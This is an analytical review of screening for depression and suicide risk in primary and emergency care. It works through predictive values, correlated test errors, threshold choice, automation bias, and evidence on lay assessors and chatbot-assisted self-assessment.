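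The table also shows the workload, assuming clinicians spend 30 minutes with each flagged person. The earlier estimate of 7,300 hours was based on only 20 minutes each, which leaves little time to ask about past mania, alcohol and suicidal thoughts. The last two rows use a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.67, the values implied by the results for GPT-OSS in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*.

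| Test given to 100,000 adults | Prevalence | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | PPV | Hours of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 10% | 8,500 | 1,500 | 13,500 | 39% | 11,000 |
| PHQ-9 | 5% | 4,250 | 750 | 14,250 | 23% | 9,250 |
| GPT-OSS on recorded visits | 10% | 7,400 | 2,600 | 29,700 | 20% | 18,550 |
| GPT-OSS on recorded visits | 5% | 3,700 | 1,300 | 31,350 | 11% | 17,525 |

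At 10% prevalence, following up the PHQ-9 results would take six or seven clinicians a year, and they would spend 6,750 of the 11,000 hours with people who do not have major depression. Some of those people have anxiety, or symptoms just short of a diagnosis, and may welcome the conversation. Others will lose half an hour and perhaps worry for no reason.

GPT-OSS would flag more than a third of all adults. Its positive predictive value was 40% in the original study, twice the figure in the table, because 22.8% of the study's patients had high PHQ-9 scores.

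The PHQ-9 rows are uncertain too. The confidence interval for its specificity runs from 0.82 to 0.87, which corresponds to between 11,700 and 16,200 false alarms at 10% prevalence. Its sensitivity of 0.85 comes from studies that used semi-structured interviews such as the SCID, in which the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* pooled 100 studies with all types of interview, and at least a quarter of the participants with major depression scored 9 or less. With a sensitivity of 0.75, the PHQ-9 would miss 2,500 of the 10,000 depressed people.

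### Adding a second test

A service can reduce false alarms by giving everyone who is flagged a second test. Suppose it also has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, and that the two tests' errors are independent, so a person misclassified by one test is no more likely than anyone else to be misclassified by the other. The second test is positive for 7,225 of the 8,500 true cases and 2,025 of the 13,500 false alarms, so the PPV rises to 78%. Follow-up takes 4,625 hours instead of 11,000. But missed cases rise from 1,500 to 2,775, because the second test misses another 1,275 people and nobody retests those whom the PHQ-9 missed.

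The service could instead give both tests to everyone and follow up anyone who tests positive on either. That would miss only 225 cases but raise 24,975 false alarms.

Errors on successive tests are seldom independent, because whatever causes an error on one test often causes an error on the next. Someone with heart failure who scores points for tiredness on one questionnaire will score them on another. Someone who hides low mood on a form may well hide it from a chatbot. The PHQ-2 consists of the first two questions of the PHQ-9, and many American clinics follow a high PHQ-2 score with the full PHQ-9, so the same two answers count twice.

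The next table shows how much this matters when a person must test positive on both tests. It uses the same 100,000 adults and assumes that the results are equally correlated among people with and without depression.

| Correlation between the tests' errors | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 7,225 | 2,775 | 2,025 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 7,860 | 2,140 | 7,760 | 50% |
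| 1 (identical) | 8,500 | 1,500 | 13,500 | 39% |

With a correlation of 0.5, most of the gain in PPV disappears. A conversation with a clinician is a better second test than another questionnaire, because the clinician can ask why the patient is tired.

If errors were independent, 39% of people without depression would get at least one false alarm in three annual rounds of screening with the PHQ-9. Because errors are correlated, fewer people would get one, but the same people would get them repeatedly.

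Goklish, Haroz and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, measured the effect of combining two tests, using records of 26,896 emergency department visits by 7,897 adults at a hospital run by the US Indian Health Service. Nearly all the patients were American Indian. At each visit, staff had screened the patient with the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), which cover recent suicidal thoughts and any past attempt. The researchers also applied a logistic regression model that estimates risk from the patient's medical record. After 102 of the visits (0.4%), the patient attempted suicide or died by suicide within 90 days.

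| Visits flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive ASQ | 17.8% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Model's top 5% | 42.9% | 95.5% | 3.5% |
| Model's top 25% | 78.2% | 75.1% | 1.2% |
| Positive ASQ or model's top 5% | 47.8% | 93.4% | 2.7% |
| Positive ASQ or model's top 25% | 79.5% | 74.2% | 1.2% |
| Positive ASQ and model's top 5% | 12.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| Positive ASQ and model's top 25% | 16.4% | 98.0% | 2.9% |

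Flagging only visits with both a positive ASQ and a model risk score in the top 5% gave the highest PPV, but it missed 87% of the visits that preceded an attempt or death. It also wrongly flagged 0.9% of the remaining visits, compared with the roughly 0.14% expected if the two methods' false positives had been independent. Some overlap is expected because the model's predictors included earlier screening results and recorded suicidal thoughts.

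Goklish and colleagues favour acting on a positive result from either the screen or the model. Staff would continue to screen everyone, and the model would help identify at-risk patients who screen negative or are not screened. In the study period, 37.3% of all emergency visits had no recorded ASQ result. The researchers reject asking only the patients flagged by the model about suicide, partly because it would be hard to justify not asking the others. They also note that the model has little data on patients who are new to the hospital.

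The figures are imprecise because only 55 patients attempted suicide or died by it. For the combination with the highest PPV, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 3.6% to 22.1%. The model was also developed on records from the same hospital, and nobody has validated the ASQ among American Indians. Still, 41 of the 55 patients, including everyone who died, had no positive ASQ in the 90 days before the attempt or death. Relying on the ASQ alone would be unsafe at this hospital.

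### When every practice uses the same system

A depressed patient whom one GP misses may be recognised by another. If every practice in a country uses the same software with the same threshold, a patient whose answers or records produce a wrong result will get that result at every practice. The software may make no more mistakes in total than the GPs would, but it will repeatedly misclassify the same people.

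Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off than separate, less consistent judgements would. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their original analysis.

Buying software from different companies may not do much to prevent the same people from being misclassified by every system. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial systems for recognising spoken commands, facial expressions and the sentiment of written text. On one speech dataset, three companies' systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed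 on 12.9%. When one company's system improved, only 10% of the improvement, on average, was on cases that all its competitors got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on.

Language models show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping training data is one likely reason. Forecasting world events is very different from assessing patients, and the models may have seen some answers in training. But if two depression tests like those above had errors correlated at 0.78, using the second to confirm the first would raise the PPV only from 39% to 43%. A practice should not assume that a second company's model provides an independent opinion.

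Doctors' errors are not independent either. Toups and colleagues also looked at 656 photographs of skin lesions, each assessed by two AI models and two dermatologists. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did. GPs probably share errors about depression too, because a patient who is convinced that the problem is physical is likely to mislead several GPs.

Some of this agreement arises because some cases are harder than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than independence predicts, even if they have nothing else in common. Whether they agree "too much" therefore depends on which cases count as hard. Toups and colleagues deliberately did not correct for difficulty, partly because cases that are hard for software may be easy for people. They add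 that a person whom every system fails is harmed whatever the reason.

Shared errors can also be concentrated in one group. In the dermatology study, the two models failed together on the darkest skin 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' shared errors did not vary significantly with skin tone. Nobody appears to have made a similar comparison for depression, so it is unclear whether GPs or software would leave more patients with no chance of a correct result.

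Software errors can also spread faster than doctors' errors. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* notes that AI can make harmful errors at a scale no single clinician could match. If an update lowered a test's specificity from 0.85 to 0.80, it would cause about 4,500 more false alarms for every 100,000 adults tested, starting at every practice on the same day. But correcting the update would fix the problem everywhere, which is much easier than retraining thousands of doctors.

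### What a threshold implies

Raising a test's cutoff reduces false positives but misses more cases, so no cutoff is correct in itself. In *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, a cutoff of 2 on the PHQ-2 identified 94% of the people whom the full PHQ-9 classed as depressed and gave a negative result to 70% of the others. The figures were 73% and 96% with a cutoff of 3, and 55% and 99% with a cutoff of 4.

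The right threshold follows from the relative cost of the two errors. Let B be the benefit of flagging someone who is depressed, compared with missing them, and let C be the cost of flagging someone who is not. If a person has probability p of being depressed, flagging them does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

The right threshold is a risk of 10% if B is nine times C, and 50% if the two are equal. The threshold should therefore depend on what the practice does after flagging a patient. A phone call does little harm if the patient is well, so a low threshold makes sense. A drug with side effects needs a higher one. A practice that offers both may need two thresholds for the same model.

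Researchers often choose a threshold without discussing the harms of missed cases and false alarms. A common method is to take the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which gives a percentage point of each equal weight. Among 100,000 adults with 10% prevalence, one point of sensitivity corresponds to 100 people with depression, and one point of specificity to 900 people without it. The method therefore counts one missed case as equal to nine false alarms. At 5% prevalence, the ratio becomes 19 to 1, even if the illness and its treatment are the same.

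The researchers who tested GPT-OSS chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV. PPV depends on prevalence, so a threshold chosen where 22.8% of patients have high scores may be a poor one where 10% do.

Choosing a cutoff from a small study is even less reliable. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection*, the cutoff that looked best ranged from 3 to 18 across the 100 studies. Half of those studies had 28 or fewer people with major depression, so much of the variation is probably due to chance. A practice that chose a PHQ-9 cutoff using data from its own patients could easily end up with a worse one than 10.

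### Predicting suicide

Suicide is so rare that even very specific tests have a low positive predictive value (PPV). In a year, about 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide. A model with a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95% would flag about 5,000 of those 100,000 people, including four or five of the ten who die by suicide, and miss the other five or six.

Those accuracy figures are averages across studies that followed groups of patients to see who died by suicide. They come from *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 53 studies of suicide and hospital-treated self-harm, with 35 million records in total. Average sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and average specificity from 91% to 95%, depending on the outcome and type of study.

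The 82% comes from case-control studies, in which researchers select people who have harmed themselves and compare them with a chosen number who have not. Such studies tend to overstate accuracy, and their PPVs mean little because the researchers decide how common the outcome is in the sample. In one study of 600 children seen in American emergency departments, 47% were cases and the PPV was 90%. In a population where 1.5% of people harm themselves in a year, the same test would have a PPV of about 14%.

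Spittal and colleagues calculate this from the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). The ratio is how many times more likely the test is to flag someone who has the outcome than someone who does not. Multiplying the odds of the outcome before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. The average ratios in the review ranged from 6.5 to 9.9. With a ratio of 10, the PPV is 0.1% for suicide in the general population and 17% for suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm. It is 66% for repeated self-harm after such treatment, because 16% of those patients harm themselves again within a year.

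Even that 66% would be hard to achieve in practice, because hospitals mostly want predictions for the next days or weeks, and fewer patients harm themselves in that time. The review also includes a Dutch general practice study that compared patients who had attempted suicide with others seeing their GP for psychological treatment. Sensitivity was 39% and PPV was 4.6%.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models are too inaccurate either to screen for suicide risk or to decide who gets treatment, and no better than the older risk scales that many guidelines already advise against. They rated only three of the 53 studies as being at low risk of bias. But the low sensitivity is partly due to their choice of threshold. When a study reported several thresholds, they used the one that flagged the 5% of patients at highest risk, which keeps specificity near 95% but misses many people. In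 Goklish and colleagues' data, flagging the top 25% instead of the top 5% raised sensitivity from 43% to 78%. It also lowered the PPV from 3.5% to 1.2%, so a lower threshold would not solve the problem of false alarms.

### Whether a low predictive value matters

Before that review appeared, Seyedsalehi and Fazel had argued in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that a low PPV is not a sufficient reason to reject a model. A programme may still be worthwhile when most of its flags are false alarms, provided that being flagged does no harm and the response has other benefits. They want researchers to judge models by calibration and by the consequences of using them. They accept that a high rate of false alarms could lead doctors to ignore the alerts. Fazel helped to develop several such models, including one that estimates the risk of suicide after self-harm.

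Other areas of medicine do act on low probabilities. *Self-Reported Suicidal Ideation as a Predictor of Suicidal Behavior* defends the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts on these grounds. Among outpatients with psychotic disorders who answered "nearly every day", 3.5% attempted suicide within 90 days, and the paper says general medicine routinely uses tools with a lower PPV. Goklish and colleagues make a similar comparison with mammography, whose PPV can be as low as about 4%, but they acknowledge that mammography, unlike suicide screening, has decades of evidence that it reduces deaths.

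In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), Ross, Zuromski and colleagues estimated how accurate a prediction model must be to justify its cost. They simulated American adults with a primary care doctor, whose suicide rate was about 15 per 100,000 a year. The doctor would assess everyone the model flagged and offer one of two responses. A safety plan with a few follow-up phone calls cost $96 per person and reduced suicide attempts by 17%, while a course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) cost $1,088 and reduced attempts by 53%. The researchers counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year.

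| Response | Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | PPV needed for suicide attempts | PPV needed for suicide deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 17% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| CBT | 36% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Several existing models meet these requirements, at least for phone calls. Ross and colleagues compare the PPVs with the risks at which doctors already offer preventive drugs. For example, American guidelines recommend anticoagulants for people with an irregular heartbeat whose yearly risk of stroke exceeds a threshold of 0.6% to 2%.

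The benefits would be small for each person flagged. If the model had a sensitivity of 25%, phone calls would prevent about one death a year for every 200,000 adults in the programme, and the model would have flagged nearly 10,000 of those adults. Whether that is good value depends heavily on how much the health service would pay per quality-adjusted life-year. If it would pay only $50,000, the model would need a sensitivity of 57% instead of 17%, and 57% is higher than the cohort averages in Spittal and colleagues' review.

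The weakest assumption is that the responses would work for the people flagged. The evidence for both responses came mostly from people who had gone to an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. When Ross and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested the responses on outpatients identified by a model, so they recommended pilot projects rather than widespread use. If CBT were half as effective as they assumed, the model would need a sensitivity of 74%. A response could also do harm, as the online coping-skills course described earlier may have done, and no PPV would justify using a harmful response.

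Spittal and colleagues object to the economic argument because a sensitivity below 50% misses most of the people who will harm themselves, many of whom could have benefited. This is a strong objection in a hospital that treats people for self-harm. There are few enough of these patients to offer them all a full assessment and follow-up, as Spittal and colleagues recommend, and a "low risk" label could deprive someone of care they would otherwise have received. The objection is weaker in general practice, where no service could call every adult and most of the people a model misses would not have been called anyway. A cheap response to a model's alerts could therefore be worthwhile there, provided that it works and that practices don't treat everyone else as safe.

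## Assessment by people who are not specialists, and their reliance on machines

The first person to see a high score on a depression test may be a practice nurse, a community health worker or the patient. None of them has a psychiatrist's training, and even GPs miss about half of depressed patients at a single visit. A non-specialist may not know what to ask next, or may trust the score even when the patient's answers contradict it.

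### What an assessment adds to a symptom count

A PHQ-9 score only adds up symptoms, while a diagnosis of major depression requires more. The symptoms must cause serious distress or interfere with daily life, and must not result from drugs, alcohol or a physical illness. The person must also never have had a manic episode or a milder "hypomanic" one.

Someone who has slept badly for two weeks before an exam can have the same score as someone who stopped opening their post a year ago. An assessor therefore asks how long the symptoms have lasted and what they have stopped the patient from doing.

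Grief can also push a score above 10, because bereaved people sleep badly, eat little and feel low. Their sadness tends to come in waves, often set off by reminders, while the low mood of depression is more constant and more often comes with a feeling of worthlessness. But a death in the family can also bring on depression, so the assessor has to ask what the sadness is like. Heavy drinking similarly lowers mood and disrupts sleep, and some people drink because they are already depressed. It helps to ask which came first, and how the patient felt the last time they stopped drinking for a few weeks.

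Many answers are too vague to use. A patient who says "I can't go on like this" might be talking about a job or about suicide. A patient asked about periods of unusually high mood might reply, "I have my moments." The assessor then needs to find out what happened, how long it lasted, how much the patient slept and whether anyone else noticed.

### One score and three illnesses

Suppose a 42-year-old woman scores 14 on the PHQ-9. She gets three points for tiredness, two each for low mood, loss of interest, sleep, appetite and concentration, and one for moving slowly. The table gives three invented histories that would fit these answers.

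| Illness | What she says when asked | How to confirm it | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | She has felt low since losing her job four months ago, and has never had a spell of unusually high mood | Interview | Psychological therapy, an antidepressant or both |
| Bipolar disorder | At 24 she slept three hours a night for ten days, felt wonderful and ran up large debts | Detailed history, ideally with a relative's account | A mood stabiliser such as lithium, or certain antipsychotics |
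| Underactive thyroid | She is always cold, has gained weight and sleeps ten hours a night | Blood test | Levothyroxine, which replaces the missing hormone |

The PHQ-9 cannot tell these illnesses apart, partly because some of its questions combine opposite symptoms. One covers trouble sleeping "or sleeping too much", so a woman who lies awake and a woman who sleeps ten hours can get the same points. Another covers both poor appetite and overeating.

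Treating all three women for ordinary depression would harm two of them. An antidepressant without a mood stabiliser can trigger mania in someone with bipolar disorder. The woman with thyroid disease would stay ill, and her doctor might not realise why for months. According to *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health records*, an antidepressant can take 4 to 12 weeks to show whether it works, and American guidelines suggest four classes of drug as first choices. A doctor could try two or three before doubting the diagnosis.

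GPs are well placed to catch thyroid disease because they often order thyroid tests. Bipolar disorder is easier to miss, because people who seek help for depression often don't think of their good spells as illness.

### Scripted interviews and clinical judgement

Researchers have long used non-specialists to conduct survey interviews, and have developed scripts for them to follow. In a fully structured interview, such as the Composite International Diagnostic Interview (CIDI), the interviewer reads each question word for word and adds nothing. In a semi-structured interview, such as the SCID, a clinician can ask extra questions and decides whether each symptom is present.

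Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Probability of major depression diagnostic classification*, compared the two methods using data on 17,158 people from 57 studies. They grouped people by PHQ-9 score and looked at how many in each group were diagnosed with major depression. They left out the Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI), a short scripted interview that its developers designed to be over-inclusive. The last two columns of the table apply the unadjusted rates to an invented group of 1,000 adults.

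| PHQ-9 score | Diagnosed, scripted interview | Diagnosed, semi-structured interview | Adults in the group | Diagnoses, scripted | Diagnoses, semi-structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 3.2% | 1.2% | 800 | 26 | 10 |
| 7–15 | 21.4% | 20.8% | 150 | 32 | 31 |
| 16–27 | 54.2% | 72.5% | 50 | 27 | 36 |

If the clinicians are right, scripted interviews diagnose too many people with mild symptoms and too few with severe ones. This is hard to see from the totals, which differ by only eight (85 against 77), but the scripted interview diagnosed 16 more people with few symptoms and nine fewer of the most ill. A likely reason is that a lay interviewer has to accept a careless "yes" from someone who is well and a muddled "no" from someone who is very ill, while a clinician can ask what the person means.

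The result for severe symptoms is firmer than the result for mild ones. After adjustment for PHQ-9 score, age, sex, country and setting, people with high scores had half the odds of being diagnosed in a scripted interview (odds ratio 0.50). People with low scores had three times the odds, but the confidence interval ran from 0.98 to 10, so this difference could be due to chance. Each study used only one kind of interview, so these results compare different people. Levis and colleagues found three earlier studies that gave at least 100 people both kinds, and in those studies more than twice as many people were diagnosed in the scripted interview as in the other.

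A busy service would be tempted to use the MINI because it is much quicker. The odds of a diagnosis were about twice as high with the MINI as with the CIDI. *Probability of Major Depression Classification Based on the SCID, CIDI, and MINI* (Wu, Levis and colleagues, 2020) combined three such meta-analyses and found that depression was also diagnosed more often with the MINI than with the SCID, and that the odds of a CIDI diagnosis again rose less steeply as symptoms got worse.

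### The case for trained lay workers

Specialists are scarcest in low-income countries, where people who are not seen by a lay assessor are usually not assessed at all. A scripted interview that diagnoses 54% of people with severe symptoms is much better than no assessment, even if a clinician would diagnose 72%.

Lay workers can also treat people, an approach known as task-sharing. The strongest evidence comes from two richer countries, the United States and Canada. In *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression*, Singla, Silver and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,230 pregnant women and new mothers there to either a specialist or someone with no mental health degree or experience whom the researchers had trained. Both offered weekly sessions of behavioural activation, a brief therapy that helps people return to rewarding activities.

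The women's average score on a 30-point depression scale was 15.8 at the start. Three months later it was 9.27 for those treated by non-specialists and 8.91 for those treated by specialists. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a difference of up to 0.89 points, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was just below that, at 0.86. The two groups' results did not differ significantly even among women with severe symptoms, and the non-specialists followed the treatment manual more closely. At the start, 61% of the women had wanted a specialist and fewer than 2% a non-specialist, yet both groups attended about the same number of sessions. The trial had no untreated group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the therapy.

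Trials in poorer countries are mostly encouraging too. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for reducing depressive symptoms*, a 2026 review of 11 trials with 4,809 participants, found that most task-shared therapies, which non-specialists deliver, reduced depression during pregnancy or after birth. When mothers' peers delivered therapy with digital support, remission rates were at least comparable to those achieved by health workers.

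These trials tested treatment, though, and assessment may be harder to delegate to non-specialists. Behavioural activation follows a manual and suits most people with depression. In the North American trial, the research team screened patients before they met a non-specialist, excluding 232 ineligible people and referring 22 others to specialised care. The trial therefore shows that lay workers can treat women whom somebody else has assessed, but not that they could have identified a woman who needed lithium.

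### What people do with a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as when a nurse refers a woman with thyroid disease for therapy because the software labelled her as depressed. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a nurse doesn't ask a patient about suicide.

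Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Some cases came with a recommendation that the clinicians believed was from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written these recommendations, making two right for every one wrong. They scored each choice from 0 to 1 based on five experts' judgement.

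Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. Only the drop with wrong advice was statistically significant. On these averages, the advice would have to be right about 68% of the time to avoid lowering scores overall, because wrong advice lowered them about twice as much as correct advice raised them. Explanations didn't protect clinicians from wrong advice. The lowest average, 0.262, came when wrong advice included a list of the details in the patient's history that had supposedly led to it.

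But the clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. They averaged 0.356 with the recommendations, and would have earned 0.667 by following every one. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with a similar result. Doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors.

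Inexperienced people seem to be the most easily misled. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 10 trainees and 11 qualified clinicians to decide from real records whether to refer children for an autism assessment. For half of the cases, software underlined relevant behaviour and suggested an answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product.

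| Group | Result without advice | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism referral, trainees | 65% | 69% | 0% |
| Autism referral, qualified clinicians | 68% | 56% | 67% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | Not reported | 80% | 20% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | Not reported | 82% | 46% |

The trainees' 0% is based on only four decisions, so it is weak evidence by itself. In one of the autism cases, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence saying the child had autism, and the software wrongly suggested that the child did not. Only two of the six clinicians who saw that suggestion made the right decision. Only three of the six without the software did, so careless reading was part of the problem. Trainees were more confident with the software than without it (1.15 against 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 2), although they were no more accurate.

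Leroy and colleagues recommend teaching clinicians about AI. The antidepressant experiment gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about it. Yet the more familiar clinicians chose worse drugs on average and were more confident in their choices. Familiarity may have led them to dismiss the advice without making them better at judging it.

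Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as a machine without having seen its suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients with a range of difficult conditions. In some consultations, software built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the software and 62.3% without. When the software was wrong, they made the same mistake in 55.8% of cases if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% if they could not. Automation bias therefore explains at most the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software.

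None of these experiments tested nurses or lay workers using a depression score. The closest participants were the trainees in the autism experiment, but they had at least begun medical training.

### Patients who assess themselves with a chatbot

Patients are the least trained assessors. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches.

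Given the full description, the models alone identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

Information was lost at two points in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details, and the person supplied more later in only seven of those 16. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations. But they offered 2.2 possibilities on average, only a third of which were correct, and people chose poorly among them.

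All ten cases were physical illnesses, such as gallstones and pneumonia, and the models date from 2024. Current models ask better questions, so the gap may have narrowed. It could be wider for depression, because patients have little reason to volunteer the details that matter most. The woman with bipolar disorder is unlikely to tell a chatbot about the ten wonderful days she had at 24 unless it asks. Patients may also steer the conversation towards what they already believe. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, a 2026 simulation, all six models tested became markedly less accurate when the simulated patients had biased ideas about their illness.

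Bean and colleagues' results also cast doubt on testing with simulated patients, a method used in several studies of psychiatric chatbots. When the researchers replaced their participants with a language model, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but its success in each case was unrelated to how well real people did on it. A chatbot that performs well with simulated patients may therefore fail with real ones.

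### Clinicians' questions and a model's arithmetic

Machines look more useful when a trained person has collected the information. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes a study of 89,957 patients at 12 hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in the United States. Clinicians had asked each patient about suicidal thoughts, plans, past attempts, and other risk and protective factors. They recorded up to 87 items and rated the overall risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers trained models on the same 87 items and compared how well the ratings and the models predicted an emergency visit for a suicide attempt within 90 days.

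| Setting | Patients who attempted suicide | AUROC, clinician's rating | AUROC, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The model used only information that the clinicians also had, but it weighed the answers better. The clinicians had asked all the questions. This supports combining clinicians and the model more than replacing either.

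The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians. They had only four ratings to choose from, so many patients tied, which lowers the AUROC if the clinicians could have ranked them more finely. Clinicians also presumably did more to protect the patients they rated as high risk. If that prevented some attempts, correct ratings would look like mistakes. Neither problem seems likely to explain the whole gap in the emergency department, where the clinicians' ratings were only a little better than chance.

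Adding information from other sources might improve prediction further. Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, combined a suicide questionnaire that staff gave in person with a model based on medical records. Across 120,398 encounters, the combination predicted suicide attempts better than either alone. In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, a study of 1,818 emergency patients, models using patients' answers to a brief questionnaire improved prediction, and did best when they also used medical records, clinicians' assessments or both. All of these studies measured prediction, so they can't show whether clinicians would have used the models' estimates well.

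### Whether a machine is the better non-expert

A machine is likely to be better at getting through a fixed list of questions than a nurse with ten minutes and no psychiatric training. The nurse will probably skip some of the questions, whereas fatigue and embarrassment don't affect what the machine asks. The machine also weighs 87 answers by the same rule every time.

Applying a rule consistently helps only if the rule is right. Scripted interviews are designed to be consistent, yet they appear to miss many of the most severely ill people. Software that treats a score of 14 as depression will mislabel every patient whose score of 14 is due to an underactive thyroid. Language models are also less consistent than a scoring rule. In Bean and colleagues' study, two participants gave the model very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the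 other to lie down in a dark room.

A trained lay worker can get information that a questionnaire or text chatbot cannot. The worker can notice that a patient is shivering in a warm room or smells of alcohol, and can ask the patient's sister about a ten-day period of little sleep. It is unknown how far this makes up for human forgetfulness. Finding out would take a randomised comparison of trained lay workers, current chatbots and the two together.

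Until then, it is sensible for software to supply the questions and add up the answers while a trained worker talks to the patient and refers doubtful cases to a clinician. The worker could also record a judgement before seeing the software's result. The antidepressant, autism and Spanish experiments don't show how much this would reduce automation bias, because clinicians saw the advice before making their own judgement. Recording a judgement first would do little for a worker who had too little training to form one.

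## What happens after a person is flagged

A positive result helps a patient only if someone sees it, talks to the patient, works out whether they are ill and offers treatment. The patient then has to start the treatment, and it has to work. Patients drop out at every step, so a test that finds many cases can still lead to few recoveries.

### How the gains shrink

The share of flagged people who benefit is a product of probabilities:

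P(benefit) = P(seen) × P(discussed) × P(confirmed) × P(offered) × P(started) × P(works)

The table follows 1,000 patients who score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, and each probability applies only to people who have passed all the earlier steps. Three of the six percentages come from research, and the other three are invented. Where 10% of the people tested have major depression, about 39% of those the PHQ-9 flags have it. In one primary care trial, 37% of patients who screened positive accepted an immediate offer of treatment (Löwe, Braunschneider and Kohlmann, 2024, *Depressionsscreening in der Hausarztpraxis*). About one in eight people who take an antidepressant improve because of it.

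| Step | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the patient | | 1,000 |
| The doctor sees the result | 90% | 900 |
| The doctor discusses it with the patient | 80% | 720 |
| The doctor confirms major depression | 39% | 281 |
| The doctor offers treatment | 75% | 211 |
| The patient starts treatment | 37% | 78 |
| The patient improves because of it | 12.5% | 10 |

Of 1,000 people flagged, 390 have major depression, and about ten of those 390 get better because of treatment that followed the flag. Some of the ten would have found treatment without the test, and many of the other 380 will recover on their own.

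A more accurate test would barely change the number of people who benefit. A test with no false alarms would spare 610 people an unnecessary conversation, but it would flag the same 390 depressed people, and ten would still benefit. If it also found every depressed person, only 11 would benefit, because the PHQ-9 already finds 85% of them. Persuading twice as many patients to start treatment would raise the number who benefit from ten to 19.

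On these figures, a trial with 250 flagged patients in each group would include only two or three who benefit, too few to noticeably change a group's average score.

### Telling the doctor and the patient

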